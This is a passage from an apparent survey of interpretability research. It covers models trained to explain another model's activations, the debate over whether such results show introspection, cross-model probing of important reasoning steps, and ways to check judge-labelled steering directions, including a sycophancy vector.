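A second model can also take in an activation and describe it, instead of labelling text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this for Llama 3.1 8B. They took feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, each with an existing description of the text that activates it. They inserted each direction into an explainer model's input where a token's vector would normally go, and trained the explainer to produce the description.

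An explainer from another model also needs a linear projection into its own space. The researchers usually initialized this projection randomly and trained it together with the explainer. For Llama 3.1 70B, they also tried fitting it on ordinary web text first, so that training started with a map that aligned the two models' spaces.

The table shows two scores out of 100. The first is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how well the explainer's descriptions of new features matched the existing descriptions. The second measures how well a description of a whole activation, instead of a single feature, predicts which tokens the activation responds to.

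| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, random projection | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer: description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

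The subject model and its close relatives did best, even though the 70B model is far more capable. Fitting the projection beforehand closed most of the 70B model's gap on features and more than half of it on whole activations. Qwen never had a fitted projection, so one might raise its scores too. Qwen also learned more slowly. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, compared with 71% to 89% for the Llama explainer. This would be expected if Qwen had to learn the projection as well as the task.

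Factors other than similarity to the subject also matter. When Li and colleagues repeated the feature test with the base version of Gemma 2 9B as the subject, its post-trained version scored 57, the base model itself scored 43, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34. Post-training apparently improved the model's ability to give descriptions by more than enough to offset any shift in its activations.

These scores depend on other models' labels as well. The existing descriptions were generated automatically. When a person checked 100 of the explainer's answers that had scored zero, about 44% of the zeros were due to poor existing descriptions. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its existing description was about computational processes, while the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. Errors by GPT-4.1-mini accounted for another 11%.

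The researchers also compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings with a person's on 100 pairs of descriptions, without selecting for pairs whose scores were far apart. The two gave the same answer on 64 pairs, counting ties as a possible answer, and preferred opposite descriptions on only three. The task differs from the persona-vector test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower agreement suggests how much the choice of pairs can affect the result.

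### Is it introspection?

Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own computations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations follows from the architecture. Its layers already work in its own activation space, while another model's space must first be aligned with it. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires internal states that represent the model's other internal states, and that explaining an activation well doesn't show that a model has them. A model also uses its activations to classify the sentiment of a film review, which isn't normally called introspection.

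The 70B model's results support this reply, since a better map removed much of its disadvantage. But a shared space can't explain the results of another experiment by Li and colleagues, in which the explainer received only text. The subject answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the subject would answer without the hint. Qwen3 8B predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's in 58%. Llama predicted its own behaviour in 64% of cases, while Qwen predicted Llama's in 57%.

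This also has a simple explanation. An explainer that began as a copy of the subject can work out its own answer without the hint, and the subject will usually give the same one. Binder and colleagues had already raised this possibility in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers and found that each model predicted itself better than another model trained on its behaviour did. They noted that a model could do this by simulating its own response and reading off the property. Singh and colleagues accept that this self-simulation is a kind of privileged access, because another observer can't recover the response from the prompt, but they deny that it requires the model to represent its own states.

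Singh and colleagues also show that a model can appear to introspect when it is only reading its input text. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned from a few examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. The inputs were short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels just as well from the input token vectors alone, before any layer had run. In another version of the experiment, they computed labels that were no longer linked to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell to near what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

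### Reading a property from another model's activations

The self-advantage doesn't extend to every property. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied which steps in a model's mathematical reasoning are important, meaning the model can't reliably reach the right answer without them. They labeled the steps by removing them one at a time and checking the answers, rather than by asking a judge. Probes on the model's activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

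The researchers next ran each model's reasoning through the other four models and trained probes on those models' activations to predict the same labels. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the activations of the model that wrote the reasoning. Three of the five models are DeepSeek models built on Qwen, but the result also held for pairs that included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B or OLMo 3 7B. Probes trained on a network with random weights were less accurate, but still better than chance.

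This is compatible with the results on explainers because the tasks differ. An explainer has to interpret a vector from the subject's space, so it needs a good alignment map. In the reasoning experiment, each model processed the text itself and had its own probe, so no activation passed between models. Researchers can therefore study a property of a text with any model that represents that property well, but they need an alignment map to have another model interpret a particular activation from the subject.

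Nikankin and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which steps were important, and it was right at most 60% of the time. They argue that the text alone is probably not enough to identify these steps. But the other models also received only the text, so the information in their activations must be recoverable from it. Gemini may have done badly because it received only instructions, while the probes learned from labelled examples. Or its activations may have contained more information than its verdicts did, as Mukherjee and Sitaram found for other judges.

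### Checking a judge-labelled direction

A developer can start by relabelling the replies with a second judge and comparing the two directions. If they differ a lot, at least one combines the intended trait with something else. Similar directions don't rule out a problem, because the judges may share a mistake, and even a real fault may change the direction only slightly. Having people label the replies on which the judges disagree is more useful. In the made-up example, a second judge that was right about sycophancy would disagree with the first only on effusive corrections, which would show that the first judge was mistaking warmth for sycophancy.

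The developer can then restrict the comparison to equally warm replies. The difference between flagged and unflagged replies is (3, 0) among both the cool and the friendly ones. The effusive replies drop out because the judge flagged them all. This recovers the correct direction from faulty labels, but only if someone has measured warmth. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes similar balancing for its own case. It also suggests removing the directions for the answer words from the vector and testing whether the vector still works on a different reasoning rule.

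Another option is to do without a judge. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and used the requested emotion as the label. The resulting directions reflect what the model associates with each emotion. They still picked up unrelated properties, so the researchers removed the main directions along which activations varied on emotionally neutral text. This can also remove part of a trait that overlaps with those directions.

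Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the directions by intervention. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities by how often it chose them. The activities it preferred tended to activate the direction for "blissful", and the ones it avoided tended to activate "hostile". When the researchers added the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity, it chose that activity more often, and adding "hostile" had the opposite effect. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how strongly each direction had been associated with the model's preferences. Because the test measured the model's own choices, a judge's standard could not influence the result.

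Intervening on a direction can show that it has an effect, but not which part of it causes the effect. To find out for the sycophancy vector, one would have to steer with the agreement part and the warmth part separately, and count how often the subject model endorses statements known to be false. If the warmth part doesn't change that count, it doesn't belong in the vector. If it raises the count, warmth makes this model more sycophantic, and the judge was responding to something relevant even though it mislabelled some replies.
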